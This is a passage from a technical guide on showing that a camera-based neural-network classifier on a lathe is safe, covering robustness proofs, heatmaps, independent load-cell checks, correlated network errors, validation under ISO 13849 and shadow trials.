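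Suppose the lathe's developers prove local robustness for all 1,000 photographs of D parts with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Each proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look the same to a person. The next D part has a scratch in a different place, or lies a millimetre further to the left, so some dark pixels are now bright. The new image is outside every proven region if it differs from each of the 1,000 photographs by 0.3 in even one pixel.

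The proofs don't cover the permitted range of lighting. A 20% drop in brightness lowers a pixel value from 0.8 to 0.64, a change 16 times the proven distance. Verifiers can cover brightness changes directly by using a single variable factor to scale all the pixels, but the result still applies only to the photographs in the test.

A network can also be locally robust when its classification is wrong. If it classifies a D part as A, which would be a dangerous error at the lathe, it may be possible to prove that it classifies every nearby image as A too.

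### Adding proofs to a statistical bound

Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, combine proofs with a sampling bound. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and such a bound limits a model's true error with a stated confidence. For a fixed model tested on $m$ independent examples, a simple version is

$$\text{true error} \le \text{measured error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

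with confidence $1-\delta$. Suppose a verifier has also proved that the model makes no errors in some region of the inputs, and that a share $p$ of all inputs in use falls in that region. Walker and Lomuscio show that the margin after the plus sign then shrinks as $p$ grows. For 100 test examples and a measured error of 5%, a region with 4.5% of the inputs reduces the margin by a tenth, and one with 21% halves it.

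By the paper's formula, halving the margin with more test data would take four times as many examples, an increase of 300%. (The paper's own figure of 4,300% doesn't match this.) A proof that covered a substantial share of the inputs could therefore replace a lot of testing.

However, the proven region would not help with the lathe's clean result unless it contained more than 99.7% of D parts, because the 0.30% bound is the same wherever among the inputs the errors lie. To meet the lathe's limit by proof alone, the region would have to contain all but one in three million D parts, and confirming that from a sample would again take nine million parts.

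Walker and Lomuscio acknowledge that nobody knows $p$ exactly and show how to estimate it from a separate sample. They leave practical use to future work. For photographs, the estimate would probably be close to zero, because hardly any new image falls within a tiny distance of an old one.

### Checking every input of a small network

Some networks have so few possible inputs that developers can check them all. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center do this for simplified versions of a system that warns pilots of a collision. A table holds the right advice for every situation, but it needs at least 4 GiB of memory, and a current flight management computer has about 512 MB. A neural network can store most of the advice in far less space, with some errors.

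The Safety Net method runs every input in the table through the network and compares the network's answer with the table's. Whenever the network is wrong, the method saves that input and the correct advice in a smaller correction table. In flight, the system checks the correction table first and uses the network only if the input isn't there.

| System | Networks | Inputs per network | Network right without correction | Total size |
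|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning left or right | 40 | 53,792 | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| Climbing or descending | 9 | 4,053,465 | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

In the second system, each network gets about 90,000 inputs wrong on average, which makes it less accurate than the lathe's classifier. The complete system still gives the right advice for every input in the table. A less accurate network needs a larger correction table but doesn't make the system less safe. Christensen and colleagues train and test on the same data. This would be a mistake for the lathe's classifier but makes sense here, because the network will never receive an input outside that data.

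The guarantee covers only the values in the table. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest listed value, so its behaviour between listed values depends on the rounding. The example also fixes the speeds of both aircraft in the system for turns. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full systems have up to 10,000 times as many inputs. Even at this reduced scale, training took 77 hours for the first system and 269 hours for the second.

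A camera image has far too many possible values for this method. Even a picture of 10 × 10 pixels, each either black or white, has $2^{100}$ possible versions. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. For a greyscale photograph of 100 × 100 pixels with 256 levels, the number of possible versions is about 24,000 digits long.

The other problem is that no table of right answers exists for photographs, and a faster computer wouldn't solve that. Most combinations of pixels are noise and show no part. For the rest, somebody would have to decide which part type each one shows, and if anyone could complete such a table, the lathe wouldn't need to learn from examples.

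### What a heatmap shows

Explanation methods try to show which parts of an image influenced the answer, usually as a heatmap laid over the photograph. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, starts from the network's last convolutional layer, which produces several coarse maps of where it detected certain patterns. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each map affects the output for a chosen class, adds the maps weighted by these strengths, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

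At the lathe, a heatmap could reveal that the network relies on a shortcut such as the blue tray, and producing one takes little more computation than running the network again. But a heatmap centred on D's flange doesn't show that the answer is right, because a network can rely on the right region and still misclassify the part. *RobustDefect-LLM*, which displays Grad-CAM heatmaps to inspectors, warns against treating them as proof of a correct prediction.

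### Using heatmaps to find missed defects

In *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use heatmaps to flag defective parts that a network has classified as sound. They compare Grad-CAM, whose heatmap depends on the chosen class, with FullGrad, whose heatmap is nearly the same for every class and marks whatever stands out from the background. If a part has a defect, Grad-CAM's heatmap for "defect" tends to overlap with FullGrad's, even when the network classifies the part as sound.

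They measure overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area that two maps share divided by the area that either covers. With $G$ for the Grad-CAM maps and $F$ for the FullGrad map, the indicator is

$$\Delta\text{IoU} = \text{IoU}(G_{\text{defect}}, F) - \text{IoU}(G_{\text{sound}}, F)$$

The system flags a part as suspicious if the network classifies it as sound and the indicator exceeds 0.2. An enhanced version first changes the image slightly to raise the output for "defect", so that faint defects become more prominent.

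Dong and colleagues tested this on two public collections of photographs of electrical commutators. In the smaller one, the network missed one of 16 defects. The indicator caught it, but also flagged 21 of 105 sound parts. The larger test had 110 defective and 894 sound parts, and they tried two networks on it:

| Network | Check | Missed defects caught | Sound parts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Confidence below 0.95 | 2 of 19 | 13 of 887 |
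| First | Heatmap indicator | 10 of 19 | 64 of 887 |
| First | Enhanced indicator | 17 of 19 | 468 of 887 |
| Second | Heatmap indicator | 10 of 14 | 118 of 881 |
| Second | Enhanced indicator | 14 of 14 | 631 of 881 |

The indicator found errors that the network had made with high confidence, which a threshold on the score can't do. The paper's headline result of 100% recall comes from the last row, where the enhanced indicator also flagged 72% of the sound parts that the network had accepted. Flagging 72% of accepted parts at random would have caught about 10 of the 14 misses, so the heatmaps add information, but the indicator raises many false alarms. Because the test included only 14 misses, the indicator could still overlook up to 19% of misses, according to the zero-failure formula.

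The method distinguishes only "defect" from "sound", and Dong and colleagues leave more classes to future work. A version adapted for the lathe would compare the maps for D and A whenever the classifier outputs A. If it flagged 72% of correct A outputs, it would interrupt production about 14 times an hour. The developers also have no example of a D part misclassified as A, so they cannot test either this check or the confidence threshold on that error.

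### When heatmaps mislead

Different methods can produce different heatmaps for the same network and image. *Evaluation of Explainable AI methods for Classification Tasks in Visual Inspection* (Forcher, Menold and colleagues, 2023) compares three such methods at Bosch, on a network that finds coating faults on fuel-injection parts. To measure the heatmaps' correctness, the researchers altered each image slightly in the way its heatmap indicated and measured how much the network's output changed. They scaled the results so that the plain gradient method scored 1.

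The second method, a deconvolutional network, scored −0.05, and its heatmaps were so noisy that Forcher and colleagues advise against using it for this task. The third, guided backpropagation, scored 0.00, but Forcher and colleagues still consider it useful because its heatmaps were the least noisy and highlighted all three faulty areas in the example image.

That judgement seems generous. The same paper cites earlier work which found that guided backpropagation gives the same heatmap for a network with random weights as for the trained one. Such a heatmap can't show what the network has learned. It may highlight a scratch only because the scratch has sharp edges, and an engineer who already knows where the scratch is will find the picture convincing.

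*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) sets a stricter rule for detectors of AI-generated images. It accepts a heatmap as an explanation only if deleting the highlighted area changes the detector's score more than deleting the area chosen by the best of three trivial methods. One picks pixels at random, another the centre, and the third the edges in the image, all without using the detector.

The lathe's developers can apply this rule to their photographs of D parts. If the heatmap highlights the flange, they should cover the flange and, separately, an equally large area in the centre of the image. If D's output falls just as much when they cover the centre, they have no evidence that the classifier recognises D parts by the flange.

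## Designing the machine so that a wrong class does no harm

The lathe's builder can change the machine so that it no longer throws a D part misclassified as an A, or so that another device catches the mistake before the spindle starts, instead of testing nine million D parts. The best changes make the classifier's errors harmless, and the others raise the error rate it is allowed.

### Removing the dependence

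If the builder caps the spindle at a speed that is safe for D, the classifier can misclassify every part without injuring anyone. In the example, the chuck and guard can hold a D part at the speeds used for B and C, so the cap slows only A parts.

Suppose the cap halves A's speed, and cutting takes up 30 of the 60 seconds the cell spends on each A part. The tool advances a fixed distance per turn, so the cutting time doubles and an A part takes 90 seconds. With about 19 A parts in every 60, output falls from 60 parts an hour to about 52. A factory with spare capacity may accept that 14% loss, and one without it knows how much output a more complicated solution would save.

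The spindle drive should enforce the speed limit, because a wrong class cannot change it there. The limit is then an ordinary safety function, which the builder can assess under ISO 13849-1. The class also sets the clamping force, so the builder has to test a D part at the speed limit with the lowest clamping force that any program uses.

A fixture can remove the dependence on the classifier without slowing A parts. If D has a wider flange than A, the builder can put a plate over the loading station with an opening that A fits through and D doesn't. A coded switch allows A's program to run only while the plate is in place. The factory then has to machine its A parts in batches. Two ten-minute fixture changes in an eight-hour shift would take up about 4% of its production time. The plate works in any lighting, but a heavy part of the unlisted type E could still pass through if its flange were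 narrow.

### A check that measures something else

If the factory needs to run mixed parts at full speed, the builder can add an independent check. A load cell, which measures force, can weigh each part at the loading station, and a separate circuit can block A's speed for anything heavier than an A. If a D weighs four times as much as an A, the two are easy to tell apart by weight. The circuit would also block A's speed for a heavy type E.

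| Check | What it measures | How it could miss a D |
|---|---|---|
| Load cell | Weight | The part leans on the side of the station |
| Diameter gauge | Width of the flange | The gauge touches the shaft instead |
| Barcode reader | The code on the part or its tray | Someone put the part in the wrong tray |

Let $p$ be the share of D parts that the classifier reads as A, and $m$ the share of those misread parts that the check also misses. With 3 D parts an hour and a target of $10^{-6}$ dangerous events an hour, the classifier's limit becomes

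$$p < \frac{3.3 \times 10^{-7}}{m}$$

The zero-failure formula then gives the number of clean D parts that the test needs:

| Misread D parts that the check misses | Limit on D read as A | Clean D parts needed | Production time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no check) | $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 9 million | 340 years |
| 1 in 100 | $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 90,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 9,000 | 125 days |
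| 1 in 9,000 | $3.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 14 days |

If the load cell misses one D part in 1,000, and its misses are independent of the classifier's errors, 9,000 D images classified without an error are enough. The builder also has to test the load cell, which takes about 3,000 D parts without a miss. Dividing the 5% risk of a wrong conclusion between the two tests raises these numbers to about 11,000 and 3,700, which are still feasible.

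Independence matters because $m$ refers only to the parts that the classifier misreads. Suppose a D leans against the side of the loading station. It looks shorter to the camera, and the load cell carries only some of its weight. The cell may miss one in 1,000 of all D parts but one in 100 of those that the classifier misreads, in which case the test needs 90,000 clean images. The developers can't measure $m$ directly, because they have no example of a D read as A, so they have to look for causes that could make both the classifier and the load cell fail.

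### Looking for common causes

A common cause is a single event or condition that makes two protections fail together. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider's protection systems, explains that engineers have to judge a component's independence relative to the other protections and for a particular failure. For example, the load cell is independent of the camera if a lamp fails, but not if a part leans.

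The paper suggests examining shared services, electrical and mechanical separation, functional dependencies, and the way people operate and maintain the equipment. The lathe's builder could start with these:

| Shared element | How it could defeat both checks | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Loading station | A leaning part looks and weighs like an A | Place D parts badly on purpose |
| Power supply | A voltage dip corrupts both readings | Lower the voltage during a cycle |
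| Controller | It uses the class and weight of the previous part | Interrupt both signals between parts |
| Maintenance | A technician sets up both devices with the same wrong part | Use certified weights for the load cell |
| Final switch | Both checks rely on one contact that has stuck | Test the contact at every start |

Using different technologies reduces some of these risks, but the paper warns against confusing diversity with independence. A camera and a load cell work on different principles but can share a power supply.

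Duplicating a device protects against only some faults. The catalogue of safety architectures in *SafeDSE* (2026) separates random hardware faults, which a second copy can catch, from systematic faults, which need a different design. A second load cell of the same kind would help if the first one broke, but both would read low for a leaning part.

Shared software can also create a dependence that isn't obvious from the wiring. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) shows that a verified safety layer can use the output of a learned function and keep its guarantee, as long as that function is independent of the one the layer is checking. If the weighing program used the classifier's network to judge whether a part was lying flat, one error in the network could defeat both checks.

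### Retraining can weaken the check

Retraining the classifier can change $m$ as well as $p$, because the share of errors that a monitor catches depends on the system it monitors. For this reason, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call solutions such as multiplying the new $p$ by the old $m$ "illusory".

Researchers tested how training a neural network affects a separate safety monitor. In their simulation, the network drove a car and the monitor could stop it using a laser scanner. They saved the network at several stages of training, recorded its crashes, and replayed each run with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds. More training could make the monitor less effective, and could even make the car less safe overall when the network on its own had become safer.

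The same could happen at the lathe. Suppose the classifier reads 100 in a million D parts as A, 99 because of coolant and one because the part leans. The load cell catches the 99 and misses the other. After retraining, the classifier misreads only ten in a million, eight because of coolant and two because the part leans, but the load cell now misses two errors instead of one. Multiplying the new error rate by the old $m$ would give 0.1 in a million, when the true figure is 2. The builder therefore has to test the classifier and load cell together after every retraining.

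### Why a second network adds less

A second neural network looks like a cheap alternative to a load cell because it can use the same photograph. Pai describes the weakest arrangement for safety as a single channel, in which any failed element compromises the whole. Redundant or diverse elements would loosen the requirement on each one if the elements fail separately.

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, measured how often two networks make the same mistake. They trained convolutional and simpler fully connected networks on 60,000 handwritten digits and tested them in pairs on 10,000 others. A pair gave an answer only when both networks agreed. If they disagreed, the result counted as undecided.

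| Pair | Wrong when used alone | Agree on a wrong digit | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional | 0.39–0.49% | 0.21–0.25% | 0.30–0.46% |
| One of each | 0.39–0.49% and 1.51–1.60% | 0.17–0.25% | 1.44–1.58% |
| Two fully connected | 1.51–1.60% | 1.12% | 0.73% |

If the convolutional networks had made independent errors, both would have been wrong on about 0.002% of images. They agreed on a wrong digit about 100 times as often, so the second network only halved the undetected errors. Pairing different designs did little better and left more images undecided.

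Doran and Reif also trained two copies of the same network on separate halves of the data and added their outputs. Together, the copies were nearly as accurate as one network trained on all the data, and Doran and Reif considered the approach promising. But they measured overall accuracy, and a safety engineer needs to know how often both copies would be wrong on the same input.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for this. If each network has an error rate $p$ and their errors have a correlation $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong is approximately

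$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \rho\,p + p^2$$

When $p$ is small, the first term dominates. Even a correlation of 0.01 means that the second network reduces the error rate by a factor of at most 100. For the lathe's dangerous error, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Limit for each network | Clean D parts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,700 | 5,200 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 30,000 | 90,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1.8 million | 5.4 million |

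The last row is the most realistic. On handwritten letters and small colour photographs, Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of 0.71 to 0.74 between networks trained on the same data, and 0.57 to 0.66 between networks trained on separate data. Adding a layer to one network or changing the starting weights made almost no difference. A special training method could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the networks less accurate. Showing each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation more efficiently, though still not enough.

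On the images where both networks were most confident, the correlation between their errors was close to 1, so when one was wrong the other nearly always was too. Comparing two networks is therefore least useful for catching the confident mistakes that a score threshold also misses.

Proving that two networks have a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the system directly. By the formula in the paper, the lathe's builder would need roughly ten million D parts.

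### Why networks trained on the same data fail together

Two networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake. If no D part in those images has a film of coolant, neither network learns what such a part looks like, and both may classify it as A when the film hides the edge of the flange. They also learn from the same wrong labels and can pick up the same shortcut, such as relying on the blue tray. If both classify a part from the same photograph, a blurred lens removes the same information from both.

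People make the same mistakes as one another too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written separately from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

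Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, compared a wider range of models and found that, on small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. This fits with Gottschalk and colleagues' finding that an extra layer hardly matters, since adding a layer doesn't change the kind of model. Li and colleagues did not optimise their models for accuracy, and a poor model's errors may be less correlated because it makes so many.

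They also warn about foundation models, large networks that developers adapt to many tasks. The lathe's builder might buy classifiers from two suppliers who trained them on different workpieces but adapted them from the same foundation model. Both classifiers could then inherit that model's weaknesses. The builder should ask each supplier which foundation model, if any, they used.

### Six channels for a freight train

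In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) show how much a design can gain if its channels are independent. They consider a driverless freight train that must not miss an obstacle more than $10^{-7}$ times an hour, the limit for safety integrity level (SIL) 3. They conclude from published error rates that a single learned channel cannot meet this limit.

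The basic module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles independently, both miss 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. With two obstacles or periods of poor visibility a day, the module fails about $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ times an hour. The paper gives $6 \times 10^{-5}$, which doesn't match its own inputs, but both figures are far above the limit.

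The full design therefore combines three such modules and brakes the train unless all three agree. Its calculated failure rate is

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10}\ \text{per hour}$$

This is about 300 times better than required, but the calculation assumes that the three modules are independent. If the other two modules both failed on more than about 1 in 1,300 of the obstacles that one module fails on, the train would exceed its limit. The correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues measured make this a serious concern, at least for the three neural networks.

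Gleirscher and colleagues address common causes of failure. Fog affects every camera, so they expect the sensors to detect images without clear shapes and the train to stop. To check that the two channels in a module don't analyse images similarly, they propose identifying the pixels each relied on and applying a chi-square test, a standard test of independence. But two channels can use different pixels and still miss the same obstacle, so it would be more convincing to count the obstacles that both miss.

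They also point out that under the railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts only as protection against random hardware faults. They would have to base certification on ANSI/UL 4600, which allows for systematic errors from imperfect training.

### Warnings from two networks in steel inspection

Comparing networks can still make quality inspection much better. In *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework*, Wiggerthale and Reich (2025) combined model diversity, uncertainty and explanations to find defects in photographs of steel. They trained two networks of different designs, initially on separate halves of the training images. To measure uncertainty, they ran each network several times with random parts switched off and compared the outputs. The system warned an inspector if the two networks' outputs differed or if either network's uncertainty was too high.

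In the first round, the networks classified 88% and 85% of images correctly, and 1,665 images, about a quarter of the test set, triggered warnings. About 34% of these had unusual exposure, compared with 2.4% of the others. Wiggerthale and Reich then looked at heatmaps for the images without a warning and found 67 more in which the networks had based their classification on the wrong area. After they retrained the networks on altered images, accuracy rose to 97% and 98%.

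For the final test, the researchers also set brightness limits. Only six wrong answers, under 0.1% of the images, produced no warning. Two of those, about 0.03% of the images, were defective parts that the system would have let through. This is a good result for steel inspection, but a rate of 0.03% would be 900 times the lathe's limit. These results are also probably optimistic, because the researchers had already used the same test images to find the networks' weaknesses. They didn't try the system in production, and they acknowledge that it doesn't address gradual changes in the data.

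### Asking the operator

The builder could display the class and ask the operator to confirm it before the spindle starts. This is the weakest option, because the operator would have to confirm about 19 A parts an hour. Even if the classifier read 0.30% of D parts as A, the operator would confirm about 2,100 correct answers for every wrong one. With only the present 1,000 test images as evidence for the classifier, the operator could be allowed to overlook at most one in 9,000 of the wrong answers, which nobody could credibly promise for a routine button press.

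*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists unaddressed human factors as something that can defeat a safety argument based on monitors. The builder can improve the check by asking operators to enter the type before the screen shows the classifier's answer. They have just lifted the part, so they may well notice that it is four times too heavy. But a load cell can also detect the excess weight, without the risk that a tired operator misses it.

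### The safe state and the cost of false stops

When the checks disagree, the lathe must enter a safe state. Stopping the spindle and keeping the guard locked is the obvious choice. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) mentions two others, a fall-back system and restricted operation. Restricted operation could mean machining the part at the capped speed, which is safe even for a D.

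The capped speed should be the default. The lathe should use A's full speed only if all of these conditions hold:

- The classifier has answered A for a photograph of this part.
- The weight is between those of the lightest and heaviest A.
- The load cell read zero before the part arrived.
- Both readings are new since the last part left.

A broken wire, missing photograph or stuck load cell then slows production without endangering anyone. The lower weight limit also catches some leaning parts.

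*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) judges a check by its safety gain, the hazard that remains and the loss of availability. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 0.30% of D parts as A and the load cell misses one in 1,000 of those errors. The load cell then reduces dangerous events from one every 111 hours to one every 111,000 hours, which is still nine times the target rate.

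The loss of availability depends on the response to a false alarm. If the weight limits are so tight that 5% of A parts fall outside them, there will be about one false alarm an hour. Waiting three minutes for an operator each time would take 5% of production time. Machining the part at the capped speed instead would add 30 seconds, or less than 1%. It would also avoid some risk, since every stop gives the operator another reason to open the guard and handle the part. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that overzealous monitors can make the wider system unsafe.

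### When people bypass the check

People often disable protections that slow them down. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) cites a 2006 German study that found people had defeated about 37% of protective devices on machinery, temporarily or permanently, including many on newer machines. According to Eurogip, a French occupational safety body, a later IFA survey of 840 workplace safety specialists suggests that people tamper with more than a quarter of all machines. The survey also linked accidents to managers' tolerance of frequent tampering. These figures rely on specialists' estimates, but even a much lower rate would matter at the lathe.

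An argument that depends on the load cell also depends on people leaving it switched on. If someone bypasses the load cell for four hours in a 4,000-hour year, its average miss rate doubles from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. If it is out of use for a quarter of the year, the classifier would need more than two million clean D parts instead of 9,000.

*Stop defeating*, a page about a film for machine manufacturers, explains that people see a safeguard as a nuisance when it doesn't suit how they operate the machine. It gives setup, troubleshooting and cleaning as examples of work that a badly designed safeguard can obstruct. DGUV notes that manufacturers now have a duty to prevent incentives for tampering.

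The capped speed removes much of that incentive. If A's full speed requires a valid weight, unplugging the load cell only slows the lathe. An operator could still defeat the circuit by fixing the signal at A's weight, but the lathe would detect that the reading never returned to zero between parts. The builder should also record every false alarm, so that the factory can repair a badly adjusted load cell before operators try to bypass it.

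## Validating the installed machine, and keeping the result valid

The speed cap and the load cell make a wrong class harmless only if they work in the lathe as installed, with its own wiring, lamp and operators. Someone has to show that they do before production starts. Parts, lamps and network weights may change later, so the factory also has to keep checking that they still work.

### How machine builders validate a control system

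Under ISO 13849-2, validation confirms that the design of the safety-related controls supports the safety requirements of the whole machine. SIST's *Safety of machinery* (2013), the Slovenian edition of the 2012 text, describes validation by a combination of analysis and testing. The validator works from a plan and lists of possible faults, and records the results. Validation also covers software, environmental conditions, maintenance and the instructions for use.

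Most of these rules have since moved. According to ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft of the next edition, the validation clauses are now in the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, while Part 2 keeps the lists of design principles and faults. The lathe's builder therefore needs both parts.

The validator should also be independent of the people who designed the controls, as TÜV Rheinland points out in *Understanding the new ISO 13849-1 for machinery testing*, but can be a colleague from another department. For the lathe, this rules out the classifier's developers and the engineer who designed the load-cell circuit. They know which parts their systems handle well and may unintentionally choose those for the tests. Becker, in *EN ISO 13849-1 validation*, adds that validation should begin as early as possible, while there is still time to correct faults.

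ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, offers a good model for the plan. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared its 2011 and 2025 editions. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 for the companies that build robots into production cells. Each has an annex with a table that matches every design requirement to methods of checking it, and in Part 1 this table has grown from 8 pages to nearly 19. Part 2's table used to be mandatory and is now guidance, so a validator may choose another suitable method, but the main text still makes verification and validation compulsory. (For Part 1, the review calls the new table mandatory in one place and guidance in another.)

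The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". Whether people can safely work beside a robot depends on the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece, not just the robot. Whether a classifier is safe also depends on the whole application.

*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019) describes tests of a paper-cutting guillotine. The operator must press two buttons within half a second of each other before the knife moves. Testers check this in normal operation, then try unusual combinations, such as a valid cutting request that arrives together with a fault signal. They also inject faults, for example by preventing a relay from switching. The test protocol describes the expected safe response to each fault, and the testers record "passed" or "not passed". The criteria for passing are already in the plan, so nobody can adjust them to suit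 the results.

### Why a few tests can be enough

Twenty trials without a failure, all with the same injected fault, would rule out only failure rates above 14%, by the same zero-failure formula that gave the figure of nine million D parts. Engineers still accept such tests because they can trace the guillotine's circuit and program step by step and show that a broken wire always has the same effect. The test then confirms this analysis, which also covers untested cases.

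No comparable analysis exists for the lathe's neural network, since the validator can't tell from its weights which D parts it will classify as A. However, the validator can treat the classifier's answer as an input to ordinary controls and set it to any value. With a D part in the loading station, the validator sets the answer to A and watches what the lathe does. This tests the lathe's response to the dangerous error even though the classifier has never made it. Measuring how often the error occurs still requires images of real parts.

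The load cell needs both kinds of evidence. A few trials can show that the circuit blocks A's full speed when it receives a heavy reading, but testing the claim that the cell misses only one D in 1,000 still takes about 3,000 D parts.

### A validation plan for the lathe

The plan below assumes the design in which the capped speed is the default and A's full speed requires a fresh photograph and a matching weight:

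| Situation | What the tester does | Method | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong part loaded | Loads a D where the production order lists an A | Functional test | At most the capped speed |
| Unknown part | Loads a type E part as heavy as a D | Functional test | At most the capped speed |
| Dirty lens | Smears coolant on the lens until the printed mark falls below 90% of its original contrast | Fault injection | Capped speed until someone cleans the lens |
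| Camera failure | Unplugs the camera between two parts | Fault injection | Capped speed and an alarm at the next part |
| Stale image | Makes the camera resend the photograph of an A while a D is in the station | Fault injection | Capped speed and a record that the image was old |
| Load-cell disagreement | Sets the class to A with a D in the station | Fault injection | Capped speed and a record of both readings |
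| Late answer | Delays the class until the spindle has started | Fault injection | Capped speed for the whole part |
| Restart after a stop | Cuts the power while an A is turning, replaces it with a D and restores the power | Fault injection | The chuck keeps its grip, the spindle waits for a new start command, and the lathe photographs and weighs the part again |

Any of these tests fails if the machine commands A's full speed even once. A failed test could throw a part, so the tester should first disconnect the spindle drive and read the speed command. Other requirements are better checked by analysis or inspection. An engineer can check on the circuit diagram whether the camera and load cell share a power supply, and inspect the drive to confirm that the speed cap is set correctly.

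The lens test exposes a weakness in the written operating domain, under which the lathe photographs the printed mark only at the start of each shift. If coolant hits the lens ten minutes later, the lathe could run for almost eight hours with a dirty lens and receive about 24 D parts. Photographing the mark with every part would fix this.

In the stale-image test, one protection can hide the failure of another. If the check on the photograph fails, the load cell still detects the heavy D and the lathe runs at the capped speed. The tester therefore has to repeat the test with a simulated A weight, so that only the photograph check can prevent full speed. Likewise, the load-cell test has to be set up so that only the load cell can prevent full speed.

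Late answers are more likely than they may seem. When Doran had a graphics processor add two lists of numbers 300 times, the time taken varied even for this simple task. Computing time also depends on the computer. In a sensor inspection system at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, one image takes 0.8 seconds on a graphics processor and 8.1 seconds on an ordinary processor. If a technician replaced the lathe's computer with a slower model, every answer might arrive late. The lathe would then be slow but safe, provided that it never speeds up during a cut.

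The restart test includes a power cut because removing energy, a common design rule for reaching a safe state, can be dangerous here. ISO's draft makes an exception where losing energy creates a hazard, such as a workpiece coming loose when the clamping force disappears. The spindle should lose power, but the chuck must keep gripping the workpiece until the spindle stops. The new start command corresponds to the restart interlock that Hartmann and colleagues say the 2025 robot standard adds to its list of safety functions.

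Under the draft, the builder needs to check a bought subsystem that has already been validated only where it connects to the rest of the machine. For a load-cell circuit, that includes the weight limits the builder has entered. The classifier's error rate depends on the customer's parts, lamp and camera, so although a supplier may offer it as already validated, a validation in another factory is weak evidence of how it will perform in this one.

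### What 500 hours in shadow can show

A shadow trial runs the classifier on real production without letting it control anything. At the lathe, the factory could machine its parts in batches and fit the plate with the A-sized opening whenever A's program is due. The plate controls whether the spindle may run at full speed. The classifier photographs and classifies every part as usual, and the computer stores its predictions. A calibrated scale and the production order supply each part's true type.

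In 500 hours at the usual rate, the cell machines 30,000 parts, of which 1,500 are type D. If the classifier reads none of them as A, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/1500} \approx 0.20\%$$

This would still allow one dangerous error every 167 hours, 6,000 times the limit for a classifier without an independent check. Adding the 1,000 clean D parts from the test set lowers the bound to 0.12%, if the weights are the same and both sets represent the same production. With a load cell that misses one misread D in 1,000, the classifier needs 9,000 clean D parts, so the trial would take 3,000 hours.

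The trial is more informative about common errors. If the test results hold, the classifier will label about 86 other parts as D and four or five D parts as B or C in 500 hours, about 90 errors in all. If the trial produces 300 errors, the test images don't represent the production line, and the builder should also distrust the zero in the dangerous cell. The stored answers also show how often the camera fails, how long each answer takes and how many false alarms the operator would face.

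The trial will miss some problems. Five hundred hours is 21 days of continuous production, so a coolant film that appears on one day a month has roughly a 30% chance of not appearing during the trial. A June trial won't include low winter sun. Running in batches also hides stale images, because the previous part is nearly always the same type, so its photograph still gives the right answer. The factory should therefore mix the types during part of the trial, with every part at the capped speed.

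### An inspection system in use at CERN

*Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya, 2023) reports how a network performed after it went into service. CERN is inspecting more than a thousand silicon sensors for a particle detector because scratches and dust can make a sensor fail electrically. A microscope camera takes hundreds of images of each sensor. The software divides each image into 408 patches and selects the image for a human inspector if any patch looks abnormal. This is quality control, because a missed scratch could ruin a sensor but wouldn't injure anyone.

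The evaluation covered 15 scans made after deployment, with 5,030 images and 2,052,240 patches. The system found 97.5% of the abnormal images and cut the number of images inspectors had to review by about 85%. Of the 12 abnormal images it missed, ten showed light scratches or small dust particles, and two showed kinds of defect that were new to the system. Patches from one scan share the same lighting and focus, so the two million patches are not independent tests.

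Inspectors who saw only the images selected by the software would tend to approve every one as abnormal and trust the software. CERN therefore mixes in 10% of the images that the software considers normal, to keep the inspectors alert and give them a chance to find missed defects. Each of the 12 missed images had only a 10% chance of reaching an inspector this way, so on average the inspectors would see about one of them, and there is a 28% chance that they would see none. The evaluation could count all 12 because people had labelled all 5,030 images by hand.

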